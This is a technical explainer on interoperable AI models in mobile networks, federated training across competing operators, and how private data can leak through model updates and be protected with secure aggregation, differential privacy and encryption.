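Private agreement is hardest when two companies' models must work as a pair on every transmission. 3GPP calls such pairs two-sided models, and its main case is channel feedback. A base station with several antennas can aim its signal at a phone if it knows how the radio channel distorts the signal. In many systems only the phone can measure this distortion, and reporting it to the base station uses up capacity. In Nokia and Qualcomm's prototype, an uncompressed report took 71,680 bits every 10 milliseconds. A neural network in the phone, the encoder, compressed it to 2,560 bits, and a second network in the base station, the decoder, restored it.

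Engineers score the result by squared generalized cosine similarity (SGCS). If w is the original vector of antenna weights and ŵ the restored one, SGCS = |ŵᴴw|² / (‖ŵ‖²‖w‖²), where ᴴ marks the conjugate transpose. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are orthogonal.

The phone's chip vendor builds the encoder and the network vendor builds the decoder. Each regards its design as a trade secret, but a decoder can only restore messages from an encoder whose code it has learned. Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, describe three types of training that 3GPP identified in Release 18:

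- In Type 1, one party trains both halves together and delivers the other half to its partner.
- In Type 2, each party keeps its half, and the two train at the same time by exchanging intermediate outputs and gradients.
- In Type 3, each party trains its own half separately, with some shared material to make the halves fit.

Type 1 gives accurate results, but one vendor has to see the other's model. Because training happens in one place, it also needs hardly any new interface, which left 3GPP little to do. Type 2 keeps the models separate, but the two vendors have to synchronize their training systems, and the gradients can leak information. 3GPP gave low priority to studying the radio interface for Type 2, and its Release 19 work concentrated on Type 3.

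That work left two directions. In Direction I, 3GPP publishes a reference model with its parameters. The chip vendor trains its encoder against the fixed reference decoder, the network vendor trains its decoder against the fixed reference encoder, and the two products are first used together in service. In Direction II, one side gives the other either a dataset that pairs channel data with compressed messages, or an encoder's parameters together with channel data. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (Lin, 2025) reports that the Release 20 work item, approved in June 2025, covers all three options: a reference model, parameters for a standard encoder structure, and a dataset in a standard format. The work is due to continue through 2027.

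Release 20 also includes a handshake in which the phone and the base station compare an identifier. As Huang and colleagues explain, a match confirms that the two halves were trained from the same reference model, dataset or parameters. The work item still needs its specified decoder for testing encoders, its performance monitoring and its fallback to feedback without AI, because a match does not show that the two halves perform well together.

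### What Nokia and Qualcomm measured

Nokia (2024) announced the first prototype with Qualcomm in February 2024. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (Korpi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the companies trained it. Qualcomm trained an encoder together with a stand-in decoder, which it did not share. It then ran channel data through the encoder and sent Nokia hundreds of thousands of pairs of channel data and encoded messages, along with the codebook for converting the phone's bits back into numbers. Nokia trained its own decoder to recover the channel data from the messages.

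Separate training barely reduced accuracy. Qualcomm's better encoder scored an average SGCS of 0.823 with the stand-in decoder and 0.820 with Nokia's. Nokia also trained a single decoder for two different encoders, with an added input that identified the encoder, which scored 0.816. A shared decoder matters commercially because a base station would otherwise have to store one for every chip vendor. But Qualcomm supplied both encoders, so the experiment didn't test whether one decoder can work with encoders designed independently by different companies.

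The team then drove a phone prototype to ten places around a Nokia campus in New Jersey. Downloads were about 30% to 100% faster than with Type I feedback, a basic 5G format unrelated to Type 1 training. The average gain was between 62% and 68%, depending on the training data. Models trained on indoor data beat those trained on outdoor data, even though the base station overlooked a car park. The researchers think the outdoor data were too clean to prepare the models for noisy measurements. A company that receives a dataset should therefore ask how and where the sender collected it, since those conditions can affect how well its models work.

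In 2025 the companies reversed the order. Nokia trained the decoder first and sent Qualcomm the dataset. Nokia Bell Labs' *Demonstrating the value of interoperable multi-vendor AI in wireless networks* reports that the two orders performed within a few percentage points of each other, with gains of 15% to 95% over Type I feedback. Starting with the decoder lets a chip vendor retrain its encoder later without necessarily requiring the network vendor to retrain.

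Sharing a dataset hides a model's architecture better than it hides the model's behaviour. In decoder-first training, Qualcomm trained a working encoder from such pairs alone, so a recipient could presumably imitate an encoder from its dataset. The channel data can also reveal something about a phone's surroundings. Korpi and colleagues avoided this privacy problem by taking measurements with their own test equipment, and they suggest synthetic data as another solution.

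### Criticism in 2026

The New Jersey tests compared the AI system with Type I feedback, which is a weak baseline. The Type I feedback also used one set of antenna weights for the whole band, while the AI system used separate weights for each part of it. Korpi and colleagues concede that this may have inflated the gains somewhat, but doubt that it was a major factor. Shafi, Larsson and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G*, argue for comparing AI with the best conventional methods. They write that the gains in 3GPP's Release 18 study were too modest to justify the complexity of a two-sided model. In Release 19, ten sources compared AI compression with a stronger conventional format and reported SGCS improvements of 1.4% to 21.4%. These figures measure the accuracy of the feedback, not download speed, so they do not contradict the New Jersey results, but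 they suggest that an operator already using the stronger format should expect a gain much smaller than 60%.

Huang and colleagues object to standardising reference models. A fixed reference limits how far vendors can adapt their models to different environments, and that adaptability is one of the main reasons to use AI here. Vendors may also have to wait for a new reference before they can adopt a new architecture.

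*Rethinking the Foundations of Two-Sided AI Models for 6G* (Oh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much Type 2 training can reveal about the network vendor's decoder. The network vendor returns a gradient g = c·Jᵀ(x̂ − x), where x is the true channel data, x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction and c is a constant. J, the Jacobian, records how strongly each decoder output depends on each number in the compressed message. If a curious chip vendor sends the same message for two different channel samples, x₁ and x₂, the reconstruction and J stay the same, so subtracting the two gradients gives c·Jᵀ(x₂ − x₁). The chip vendor knows both samples, and with enough of them it can solve for J. In simulation, it recovered J with a normalised squared error of about 1.5 millionths and the decoder's output with an error of about 3.5%. Knowing J could also help it craft messages that manipulate the decoder.

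In their alternative, the chip vendor slightly changes its encoder's parameters and sends the outputs from before and after the change. The network vendor calculates how much the error changed, adjusts its decoder and sends back only the change in error, a single number that the chip vendor uses to adjust its encoder. In simulation, the accuracy was comparable to Type 2, and the network vendor sent over 15,000 times less data. But the method fine-tunes an encoder and decoder that already work together, so the vendors still need another way to create that pair.

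Oh and colleagues dismiss Type 3 in a footnote, citing 3GPP's study as evidence that it substantially reduces performance. Nokia and Qualcomm measured a loss of 0.003. Their result is stronger evidence for the particular method they used, but the loss may be small partly because Nokia's decoder and Qualcomm's stand-in have similar designs. Korpi and colleagues themselves call for tests on a wider range of architectures.

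### Which arrangement to choose

| Arrangement | What passes between companies | What another company could learn | Dependence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | A model file | The model's design, and perhaps traces of its training data | Only for updates |
| Purpose-made dataset | Inputs and outputs of one model | How that model behaves; the conditions in which the sender measured | Both models must stay compatible |
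| Reference model | Nothing directly | Only what the standards body publishes | Both models must stay compatible with the reference |
| Horizontal federated learning | Model updates and the combined model | Whatever the updates reveal about local data | None; each participant has a full copy |
| Vertical federated learning | Intermediate results and gradients for shared users | Which users the companies share; whatever the results reveal about them | Every prediction needs every partner |

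The choice depends first on what the model lacks. If one company's data are enough, it should train alone and hand over the finished model. If two companies' models have to work as a pair, a dataset is suitable when a few vendors can negotiate with each other, and a reference model when any phone must work with any base station. If the companies hold the same measurements for different cells, horizontal training fits. Vertical training is worthwhile only when a prediction clearly needs both companies' data about the same users and the service can continue if one company withdraws. Before either kind of federated learning, each company should train a model on its own data for comparison, because there is no reason to disclose anything if the joint model is no better.

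Horizontal training seems to suit the rural district because A, B and D all measure load per cell, and none has enough border cells to cover every situation. Each would also have a full copy of the model, so it could carry on if another left. C can supply the starting model, and D can act as aggregator if A and B accept that D will see their updates.

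## Running federated training across operators

If the operators in the rural district train the load forecast jointly, D needs a rule for combining their updates. The usual rule is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2016. Working through the method by hand shows which operators a joint model is likely to serve badly.

### One round of federated averaging

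The rounds run much as they do in 3GPP's procedure for the core network, but federated averaging specifies what happens within each one. Every participant trains its copy of the shared model for an agreed number of epochs (passes through its data), then returns its new parameters and the number of samples it trained on. The aggregator then averages the parameters, giving more weight to participants with more samples.

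If participant k has nₖ of the n samples in total and returns the parameters wₖ, the new shared model is

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

The weights come from the function that training minimises, f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(w), where Fₖ(w) is the average error on participant k's data. A company that held all the data would minimise the same function. Averaging the local models' parameters only approximates this minimisation, and the approximation gets worse as the local models move apart during a round.

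Suppose that a third operator, E, trains with A and B while D only aggregates. E is small and serves a ski resort in the next valley. One parameter of the model describes how fast a cell fills when a crowd arrives, in percentage points of load per minute. After local training, the three operators return these values:

| Operator | Samples | Weight | Local value | Weight × value | Gap to the shared value |
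|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| E | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.26 |

The weighted average is 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.74. When the ski lifts close, E's cells gain 20 points of load in ten minutes, but the shared model forecasts 7.4, so the xApp starts moving phones too late. B's cells gain 8 points, which is close to the forecast. More rounds don't help E, because its local training moves the value back towards 2.00 each time and the averaging then returns it to 0.74.

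The shared value suits E poorly because E is both small and unusual. If its cells filled at 0.70 points a minute, the shared value would suit it well, and E would benefit from 9,000 samples it did not have to collect. In a real neural network, single parameters rarely have such a clear meaning, so the only way to find out which operators the shared model serves badly is to test it on each operator's own data.

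### Remedies for the operator that the average serves badly

One common remedy, FedProx, limits how far a local model can drift from the shared one. Each participant minimises Fₖ(w) + (μ/2)‖w − wₜ‖², where wₜ is the shared model at the start of the round and μ sets how strongly the local model is pulled back towards it. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) recommends adjusting μ in every round according to how much the participants' drift varies. FedProx makes training steadier, but it does not change how much each operator's errors count. In the example, with error measured as the squared distance from each operator's own value, training still ends at 0.74 and takes longer to get there. E should therefore not accept FedProx as a cure.

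Another remedy gives extra weight to participants with large errors. *A Fair Federated Learning Framework for Collaborative Network Traffic Prediction* (Panda, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) minimises Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(w)^(q+1) / (q+1). Setting q to 0 gives ordinary federated averaging, and a very large q minimises the error of the worst-served participant. In the example, q = 1 moves the shared value from 0.74 to about 1.03, and a very large q moves it to 1.25, halfway between A and E. E's forecasts improve, but A's are now more than twice the real rise in load.

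Panda and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. They treated five nodes of one backbone network as five operators, with between 2,000 and 8,000 samples each, and trained a shared traffic forecast. Under ordinary averaging, the nodes' mean squared errors ranged from 0.056 to 0.278. The node with the fewest samples had the smallest error, so the errors did not depend on sample count alone. Raising q to 10 cut the largest error to 0.231 and raised the smallest to 0.067, while the average error barely changed. The relative spread between nodes fell by about 16%. When they used the forecasts to allot capacity, the spread in quality of service narrowed by at most 6%.

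The third option is a personalised model. E takes the shared model and trains it further on its own data, or the operators share most of the network's layers and each keeps its own final layers. E could also blend the shared model with its own. An equal mix of 0.74 and 2.00 gives 1.37. A and B lose nothing under a personalised model, so it is the easiest remedy to negotiate. However, 1,000 samples may reflect conditions particular to one winter, so E should decide how much to retrain by checking the result on data it has set aside. D's xApp would also have to load a different model for each operator's cells, and somebody would have to test each version.

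### What the experiments measured

In *Federated Learning for Performance Prediction in Multi-Operator Environments* (2023), Lan, Taghia and colleagues predicted how well a service works for its users from measurements of its servers, such as processor and memory use. Their data came from a testbed at KTH, a university in Stockholm, where six machines ran a video service and a simple database under four sets of conditions. They treated each of the 24 combinations of machine and conditions as one participant. They trained for up to 20 rounds and tried 10, 50 and 200 local epochs per round. They compared the shared model with models that participants trained alone and with a model trained on the pooled data.

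For video, the shared model beat training alone with 10, 50 and 200 epochs. For the database, it did so only with 50, and participants would have done better on their own with 10 or 200. Lan and colleagues explain that too little local training leaves the model undertrained when the rounds run out, while too much lets the local models drift apart. The best number of epochs also differed between measures of the same video service. An operator therefore can't copy the number from someone else's project and has to find it in a pilot.

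The best shared models did nearly as well as pooled training on delays that clustered around one typical value, but clearly worse on video display and audio delays, which clustered around two. Shared models could have the same problem with cell load if it has one typical level on weekdays and another at weekends, though Lan and colleagues did not test this.

*Federated-Learning-Assisted Failure-Cause Identification in Microwave Networks*, a study from Milan by Tandel, Ayoub and colleagues, examines what an operator can learn about a cause of failure missing from its own training data. The researchers used data from an Italian network of 10,841 microwave links, the radio links that often connect base stations to the rest of the network. An expert had labelled about 2,000 failures with one of six causes. The researchers divided these failures evenly among three emulated operators, then removed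 all examples of one cause from the first operator's training data, repeating the experiment for each cause.

The benefit depended on how many examples the other two operators had. When the first operator had no examples of hardware failures, which made up about half the data, the shared model reached a precision of 72% on them, meaning that 72% of the cases it labelled as hardware failures were correct. A model trained alone scored near zero, and one trained on pooled data scored 98%. When the first operator had no examples of interference, the other operators had only 12 each, and joint training brought no such improvement.

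Learning about the missing cause often made the model worse at recognising the others. The first operator's overall accuracy rose by 10% when its data lacked hardware failures and by 3% when it lacked deep fading, a severe loss of signal with causes such as heavy rain. In the other four cases, the model it trained alone was more accurate. The two operators with complete data never gained more than about 3%. Tandel and colleagues suggest that such operators may need another reason to take part, such as an economic one.

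The evidence for controllers that act on the network, rather than forecast, comes from simulation. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Open RAN Slicing in 6G Networks* (Abouaomar, Taik and colleagues, 2022) simulated one base station and three virtual operators, which rent capacity on another operator's network. Each virtual operator trained a model by trial and error to divide its bandwidth among up to five users. Training rewarded high data rates and short delays and penalized missed service targets. After every 500 training episodes, the non-real-time RIC averaged the three models, weighted by the number of users, for a total of five rounds.

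Low-delay users made up 25%, 50% and 75% of the three virtual operators' customers. The researchers swapped these proportions around for the test. Over 20,000 observations, the shared model missed the service targets less often overall than the models trained alone. This result is useful for an operator whose customers change, but the test favours the shared model because each local model faced a mix of users it had not trained on. The local models had also deteriorated during training, which makes them a weak baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the gap between simulation and live networks among the problems such controllers still face.

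Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci (2022), in *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in O-RAN Slicing*, report 11% higher throughput for high-rate slices and 33% lower delay for low-delay slices than conventional reinforcement learning achieved. They federated two xApps, one setting transmit power and the other allocating radio resources, so the figures don't measure cooperation between operators.

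### Emulated operators and the missing live trial

None of these experiments used data from separate operators. Lan and colleagues split the recordings from one testbed, Tandel and colleagues split one company's network, and Abouaomar and colleagues simulated everything. More recent work is similar. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) divides one operator's subscribers into groups, and *Vertical Federated Learning for Failure-Cause Identification in Disaggregated Microwave Networks* (2025) emulates several equipment vendors by giving each a share of the measurements.

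Parts of one network resemble each other more than two companies' networks do. Panda and colleagues had to add artificial noise to their nodes' traffic because the nodes were otherwise so alike that changing q made no difference. One expert labelled the Milan data for all three "operators", whereas real companies may disagree about what counts as interference. These differences could make real joint training less accurate than the experiments suggest, but also more valuable, since a partner's data would contain more new information. Lan's and Tandel's participants also had equal or nearly equal amounts of data, so neither study tested what happens to an operator like E.

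As of December 2026, no live trial in which competing operators trained a network model together appears to be publicly documented. In February, Vodafone (2026) announced that it and four other large European operators had demonstrated a "federated" edge, but "federated" here means that customers can run applications across the five companies' computing sites. UK operators cooperate against fraud in live service by giving banks real-time warning signs from the network, but they do not train a joint model. According to GSMA's *Scam Signal*, the interface they use covers 85% of the country's mobile users. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* describes federated detection of anomalies across slices, with implementation still in progress.

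Banks have a neutral body that can organise federated training: Swift, which carries payment messages between them. Google Cloud described Swift's plans to test federated fraud detection with 12 financial institutions in the first half of 2025. Even with a neutral organiser, the planned test used synthetic data.

### Why joint projects stall

The best evidence on what holds these projects back is *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study. From May to September 2025, Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people about federated learning between organisations. Eleven of them discussed systems already in service. The researchers then compared the problems the interviewees raised with the topics of the 200 most cited papers on the subject.

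The papers concentrated on communication overhead and on differences between participants' data. The interviewees talked about contracts, incentives, unclear evaluation and privacy law, and few called communication a major problem. The comparison is a little unfair, since researchers naturally write about technical problems rather than contract negotiations. But it shows that solving the problems in the papers would not remove the obstacles these projects meet.

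All the interviewees' projects ran under contracts, which covered matters such as the training procedure, the data each party had to supply, access to the model and penalties. A contract gives the other parties a remedy if one of them cheats, but it does not prevent cheating. Every deployed system had a single trusted coordinator, and some participants did not want to deal with the others directly. Privacy law slowed projects because rules differed between states and countries, and each organisation's lawyers had to approve the plan.

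Incentives were harder to settle. Participants worried that those with the least data would gain the most, and Kuo and colleagues found that partnerships therefore tended to form between organisations of similar size. The Milan results partly support this worry, because the operators with complete data gained little. But E's case shows that a small participant can also end up with a bad model. The outcome depends on how similar its network is to the others'. Researchers have developed methods for calculating what each participant's data are worth, but the participants and platforms in the study were not actively using them.

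Evaluation was difficult because managers wanted the joint model to be as good as one trained on pooled data. Often nobody could check this, because the law that prevented pooling the data also prevented the comparison. One researcher said a finance project failed simply because the researchers wanted the product more than the company did.

The interviewees worked in health, finance and research or for platforms that serve several industries, and the study has a mostly American perspective. Some of its findings should apply even more strongly to telecoms, because A and B compete for the same households, while two hospitals in different cities hardly compete for patients. Competition law also limits what A and B may tell each other. One interviewee suggested that two small competitors might cooperate against a larger one. That could work for regional operators, although their lawyers would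 need to review it first.

Other obstacles should be smaller. Operators already have contracts, billing arrangements and working contacts with each other through roaming and network sharing. They also use many of the same standard measurements, although vendors' versions can differ. The amount of data exchanged is also unlikely to be a major obstacle. A model with a million parameters takes about 4 megabytes at four bytes each, so sending it to three participants and back for 20 rounds moves about 480 megabytes. Links between operators' data centres can carry that easily, though much larger models or constant retraining would add more load.

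A common evaluation procedure would save each group of operators from inventing its own. In November 2026, GSMA, the operators' industry association, and ITU, the United Nations agency for telecoms, signed a letter of intent on open telecom AI. The letter is non-binding and has no funding or timeline yet, according to *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* (de Looper, 2026), so operators that want to start now will have to write their own terms.

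### What to agree before the first round

D is the obvious aggregator because A and B already deal with it. But D also sells capacity to both, so it could profit from anything their updates reveal. An independent company would have less use for that knowledge, but it would add cost and another party to trust. Either way, the contract should fix the weighting rule and specify who may check the reported sample counts, since a dishonest participant could inflate them to gain influence.

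Ownership is simple among the operators if each receives a full copy of the model and may keep using it. It is harder to settle with C, which supplied the starting model and will probably want to sell the improved version elsewhere, perhaps to a competitor of A and B. The contract should say whether C may do this and what the operators get in return. Each operator should own any personalised version it makes.

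Existing networks usually require roughly equal contributions and then give everyone the same model. That rule would exclude E in the example. Sample count is also a poor measure of value, because a load model learns little about crowds from thousands of samples taken on quiet nights. A better minimum contribution would specify what the data must cover, such as a full year and a certain number of overloads, and require participation in most training rounds. An operator that can't meet the minimum could pay a fee instead.

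E can stop sending updates at any time, but its earlier updates still influence the shared model. After a single round from the same starting model, D could recompute the average without E, which gives (0.30 + 0.24) / 0.9 = 0.60. After 20 rounds this no longer works, because A and B have repeatedly trained from a model that already contained E's contribution. Some of Kuo's interviewees were interested in guarantees that a participant can opt out. One way to provide them is to merge separately trained models only once, so that the aggregator can subtract one later. Otherwise the remaining operators have to retrain from C's original model. The contract should specify when a departing operator can demand retraining and who pays for it.

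The operators should also agree on how to compare the shared model with training alone before anyone has seen a result. Each operator sets aside its most recent weeks of data and a few whole cells for testing. It trains a model by itself, with the same design and equally careful tuning, and compares it with the shared model and its own personalised version of that model. A suitable score is the one Lan and colleagues used, the average absolute error divided by the average of the measured quantity. If a cell's load averages 40% and the forecasts miss by 6 percentage points on average, the score is 0.15. The operators should repeat the training several times, because results vary with the random starting point, and report busy hours separately.

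A and B might require a 10% lower error in busy hours. Each operator has to pass this test on its own cells, because the average across all three could look good while E's forecasts remained useless. An operator that misses the threshold in the pilot should be free to leave without penalty.

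## Keeping private data from leaking through model updates

When A, B and E train their load forecast together, the parameters they send to D depend on their measurements, so D can partly reconstruct the measurements from the parameters. The operators can limit this, but some methods are too slow for a RIC, and most give little protection when only two companies take part.

### Why an update carries information

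D can sometimes learn private information without an attack. In the averaging example, D can tell from the returned values of 2.00 and 0.50 that E's cells fill four times as fast as A's.

Model updates can also leak single records. In a neural network's first layer, each neuron multiplies the inputs by weights and adds a constant called the bias. During training, the gradient for the bias is an error signal, and the gradient for each weight is that error signal multiplied by the weight's input. If one record has the inputs 0.9 and 0.4 and the error signal is 0.5, the gradients are 0.45 and 0.20 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Anyone who sees these gradients can recover the inputs by dividing each weight's gradient by the bias gradient.

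If the participant trained on many records at once, the same division gives only a weighted average of the records that activated the neuron. One common method for separating them is to guess the data, calculate the update that the guess would have produced, and adjust the guess until that update matches the one the participant sent. This is harder if the participant ran several local training steps, because the update then mixes gradients from different versions of the model.

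### What attackers have recovered

Electricity demand is the closest match to a series of cell loads. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on models that forecast the next day's demand from the previous day's, and on a similar model for air quality. It scores the error in the recovered series from 0 (perfect) to 2. When a simple fully connected network trained for one step on one sample, the error was below 0.00001. A convolutional network was harder to attack. On one electricity dataset, the error for the input series rose from 0.08 with one sample to 0.55 with four. It fell to about 0.12 when the attack also used assumptions about daily cycles and trends, and bounds learned from similar data. Cell load also has strong daily cycles, so the same assumptions would probably help D. A recurrent network, which processes the series step by step, prevented detailed recovery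 but still leaked the trend.

Updates from individual phones can reveal where people are. *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps* (Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses real signal-strength measurements from a university campus. An attacker who saw one phone's update could recover the average location of the measurements behind it. In one example, the attacker recovered the average location for a week of data to within 20 metres. With hourly updates, the recovered points clustered around the user's home and workplace. *Geometry-Aligned Differential Privacy for Location-Safe Federated Radio Map Construction* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a model that stores the heights of obstacles on a map. A phone's update mostly changes the obstacles near it, so the update revealed the phone's position to within 7 to 9 metres at the start of training and about 30 metres later.

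Controllers that learn by trial and error can leak the situations they have met, the actions they took and the rewards they received. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) reconstructed all three in control and driving tasks, using an attacker that had 0.3% of the training data and a model of how the environment responds. For a controller that divides capacity between slices, the rewards could show which customers an operator puts first.

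These attackers only read the updates, but an aggregator can learn more if it also tampers with the model it sends out. In *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sets the first layer's parameters so that neurons respond to narrower and narrower groups of records. An algebraic test shows when a group contains only one record, which the attacker can then calculate exactly, even from a large batch. The test matters for tables of numbers because a wrong row of KPIs looks much like a right one, whereas an attacker can see whether a recovered face or sentence makes sense. The attack assumes that participants take a single training step and use the parameters they receive without checking them.

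A membership test checks only whether a particular record was in the training data. It works because models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on. In 2019, Milad Nasr, Reza Shokri and Amir Houmansadr showed on image, shopping and hospital data that participants in federated learning could run such tests against one another. In the district, everyone already knows that A trained on A's cells, so membership matters mainly for per-phone data, where it could show that a particular customer was in the area.

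### Do these results apply to network measurements?

Most of the research concerns images and text. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how attacks have expanded from single samples to large batches, to exploiting leaks that build up over several rounds, and to language models. But in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found that recovering images by matching updates is unlikely with modern networks and an aggregator that follows the rules, even when the update comes from one image. They leave open whether this holds for other kinds of data.

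Network measurements are probably easier to recover than images, because load forecasters can be small, take few inputs and predict regular patterns. But the near-perfect results for electricity came from one training step on one sample, whereas A trains on 6,000 samples, possibly several times over, before it sends anything. An honest D therefore seems unlikely to recover A's individual readings, but it could well learn averages and trends, which are what a competitor would want. A can run published attacks on its own updates to check this before it joins.

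The uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that the other participant could extract, and the partners did not extend the project. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the risks.

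### Secure aggregation

D needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation gives it that sum without revealing the individual updates. If A's update for one parameter is 4, B's is 7 and E's is −2, D receives only their sum, 9.

1. Each pair of operators agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. D may carry the messages but cannot work out the masks. A and B agree on 10, A and E on −3, and B and E on 5.
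2. In each pair, one operator adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.
3. Each operator sends D only the masked result.
4. D adds the three results, and the masks cancel.

| Operator | Update | Masks | Sent to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10 − 3 | 11 |
| B | 7 | −10 + 5 | 2 |
| E | −2 | +3 − 5 | −4 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Real systems use very large random numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked update looks random. To get a weighted average, each operator multiplies its update by its sample count before masking, and D divides the total by the combined sample count.

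The masks cancel only if everyone reports. If E loses its connection after step 1, masks totalling 2 are left over, and D gets 13 instead of 11, the sum of A's and B's updates. In a protocol that Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, participants hold pieces of one another's secrets, which D can use to rebuild the missing masks. A group of three operators can simply repeat the round without E.

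But repeating the round without E creates a bigger problem, because the two remaining competitors, A and B, can work out each other's updates. D returns a total of 11, and A subtracts its own 4 to get B's 7. The masks still hide the updates from D. With three operators, A learns only that B's and E's updates add up to 5, unless B or E tells A its own. Before agreeing to continue after a withdrawal, A and B should therefore decide whether they would accept revealing their updates to each other.

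Secure aggregation may not stop Diana and colleagues' tampering attack either, because a sum over three operators resembles one larger batch. D might still recover a record, though without knowing whose it was. Valadi and colleagues note that participants can detect such tampering by inspecting the model they receive, so A should inspect it before every round. Masking also prevents D from checking individual updates for errors or sabotage.

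### Differential privacy

Instead of hiding who sent what, operators can add random noise, so that the result barely depends on any one person. Differential privacy puts a limit on that dependence. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's data and any set of results S,

Pr[K(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(X′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, including a person's data makes any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is 148, which is a weak guarantee. The formal definition usually covers a single record, so a customer whose phone produced 50 records would get much less protection. A should therefore treat all of one customer's records as a unit.

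To apply this, A first limits how much each customer can contribute, then adds noise proportional to the largest change one customer could cause, divided by ε. Every release uses some of the privacy budget. In the simplest calculation the ε values add up, so 20 rounds at ε = 0.05 use a total of 1. Retraining next month on the same customers' data uses more. Tighter calculations, such as those based on Rényi differential privacy, allow more accuracy for the same budget.

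Suppose A calculates its parameter for how fast cells fill by averaging over customers, with each contribution limited to between 0 and 2. The true value is 0.50. Replacing one of 1,000 customers can change the average by at most 2/1,000 = 0.002. The table shows the average size of the error if A adds Laplace noise, a standard choice.

| What the noise protects | Largest possible change | Error in a single release, ε = 1 | Error per round, ε = 1 over 20 rounds |
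|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 customers | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| One of 50 customers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| A's entire contribution | 2 | 2 | 40 |

With 1,000 customers, an error of 0.04 shifts a ten-minute forecast by 0.4 percentage points of load, compared with a true rise of 5 points. With 50 customers, the shift is 8 points and the forecast is useless, so sparsely populated districts lose the most accuracy. Some of the noise cancels out over the rounds and when D averages the operators' updates, but a real model has many parameters to protect, which adds noise.

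In experiments, how well noise appears to protect private data depends strongly on the attacker used to test it. Tian and colleagues added more noise to some parts of the map than to others to mislead anyone trying to locate the phone. The attacker's error rose from about 30 metres to over 180, while the map's error rose only from 3.81 to 4.25 decibels at the highest noise level in their accuracy test. However, the attacker used the same simple method as before. The paper's "privacy budget" is a ratio of noise to signal, not ε, so it sets no limit on what a better attacker could do. When Meijer and colleagues added noise, their own attack's error rose to 0.59, but the error of an attacker trained on equally noisy updates was only 0.22.

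*Secure and Trustworthy Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) Optimization* (El-Hajj, 2025) used differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual data, in simulated joint training of a model that switches base-station units to sleep. The system cut energy use by 32% and increased delay by less than 5%. These results are for a whole security framework, so they don't show how much the noise reduced accuracy. El-Hajj added the noise to the global update, which protects participants' data from those who receive the shared model but not from an aggregator that has already seen each participant's update.

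In their O-RAN report, Adharapurapu and colleagues likewise favour adding noise when the aggregator combines the updates, because the model stays more accurate than it would if the noise were added to the raw data. If the operators don't trust D to add the noise, each can add a share of it to its own update before masking, so that D sees only a noisy total. The report suggests different values of ε for personal data and for network configuration, but says that the industry still has to agree on them.

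### A customer's privacy and an operator's secrets

Noise that protects every customer can still expose A's business information. Differential privacy for customers is designed to preserve facts about the whole group, such as how full A's cells are at six in the evening. No single customer determines that figure, so even a very small ε for each customer does not hide it.

To hide such facts, A would have to protect its entire contribution at once. This takes a thousand times as much noise as hiding one of 1,000 customers, as the last row of the table shows. An error of 40 on a value of 0.50 makes the result useless. Companies that train across millions of phones can protect each phone's whole contribution because one phone hardly affects the average. With only three operators, each contribution affects the average too much for this to work.

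Operator A therefore has to protect its trade secrets mainly by other means. It can leave out inputs that describe its capacity or plans, use secure aggregation with at least two other operators, and limit who can query the finished model. Customer-level noise is still worth adding if the training data describe individual phones.

### Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation

Homomorphic encryption lets D calculate with numbers it cannot read. The operators encrypt their updates with a public key, D adds the encrypted updates, and the holder of the private key decrypts the total. If A held that key alone, it could read any of B's encrypted updates it obtained. The operators should therefore split the key so that decryption requires every operator's part.

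Combining updates requires only addition, which has fairly low overhead. According to Adharapurapu and colleagues, schemes that support one operation, such as addition, make data 2 to 10 times larger. The 4-megabyte update considered earlier would grow to between 8 and 40 megabytes. The report advises against using older schemes of this kind in new systems because a quantum computer could break them. Newer schemes that allow a limited number of additions and multiplications resist known quantum attacks, but they make data 10 to 1,000 times larger.

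Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data, but each operation adds some distortion, so the computer has to periodically run a refresh step that takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. Encryption makes the data 100 to 10,000 times larger, so the same update would take up between 400 megabytes and 40 gigabytes. The keys that D needs for the calculation can take up several gigabytes more. Neural networks also need changes, because the encryption cannot directly handle common steps such as setting negative values to zero.

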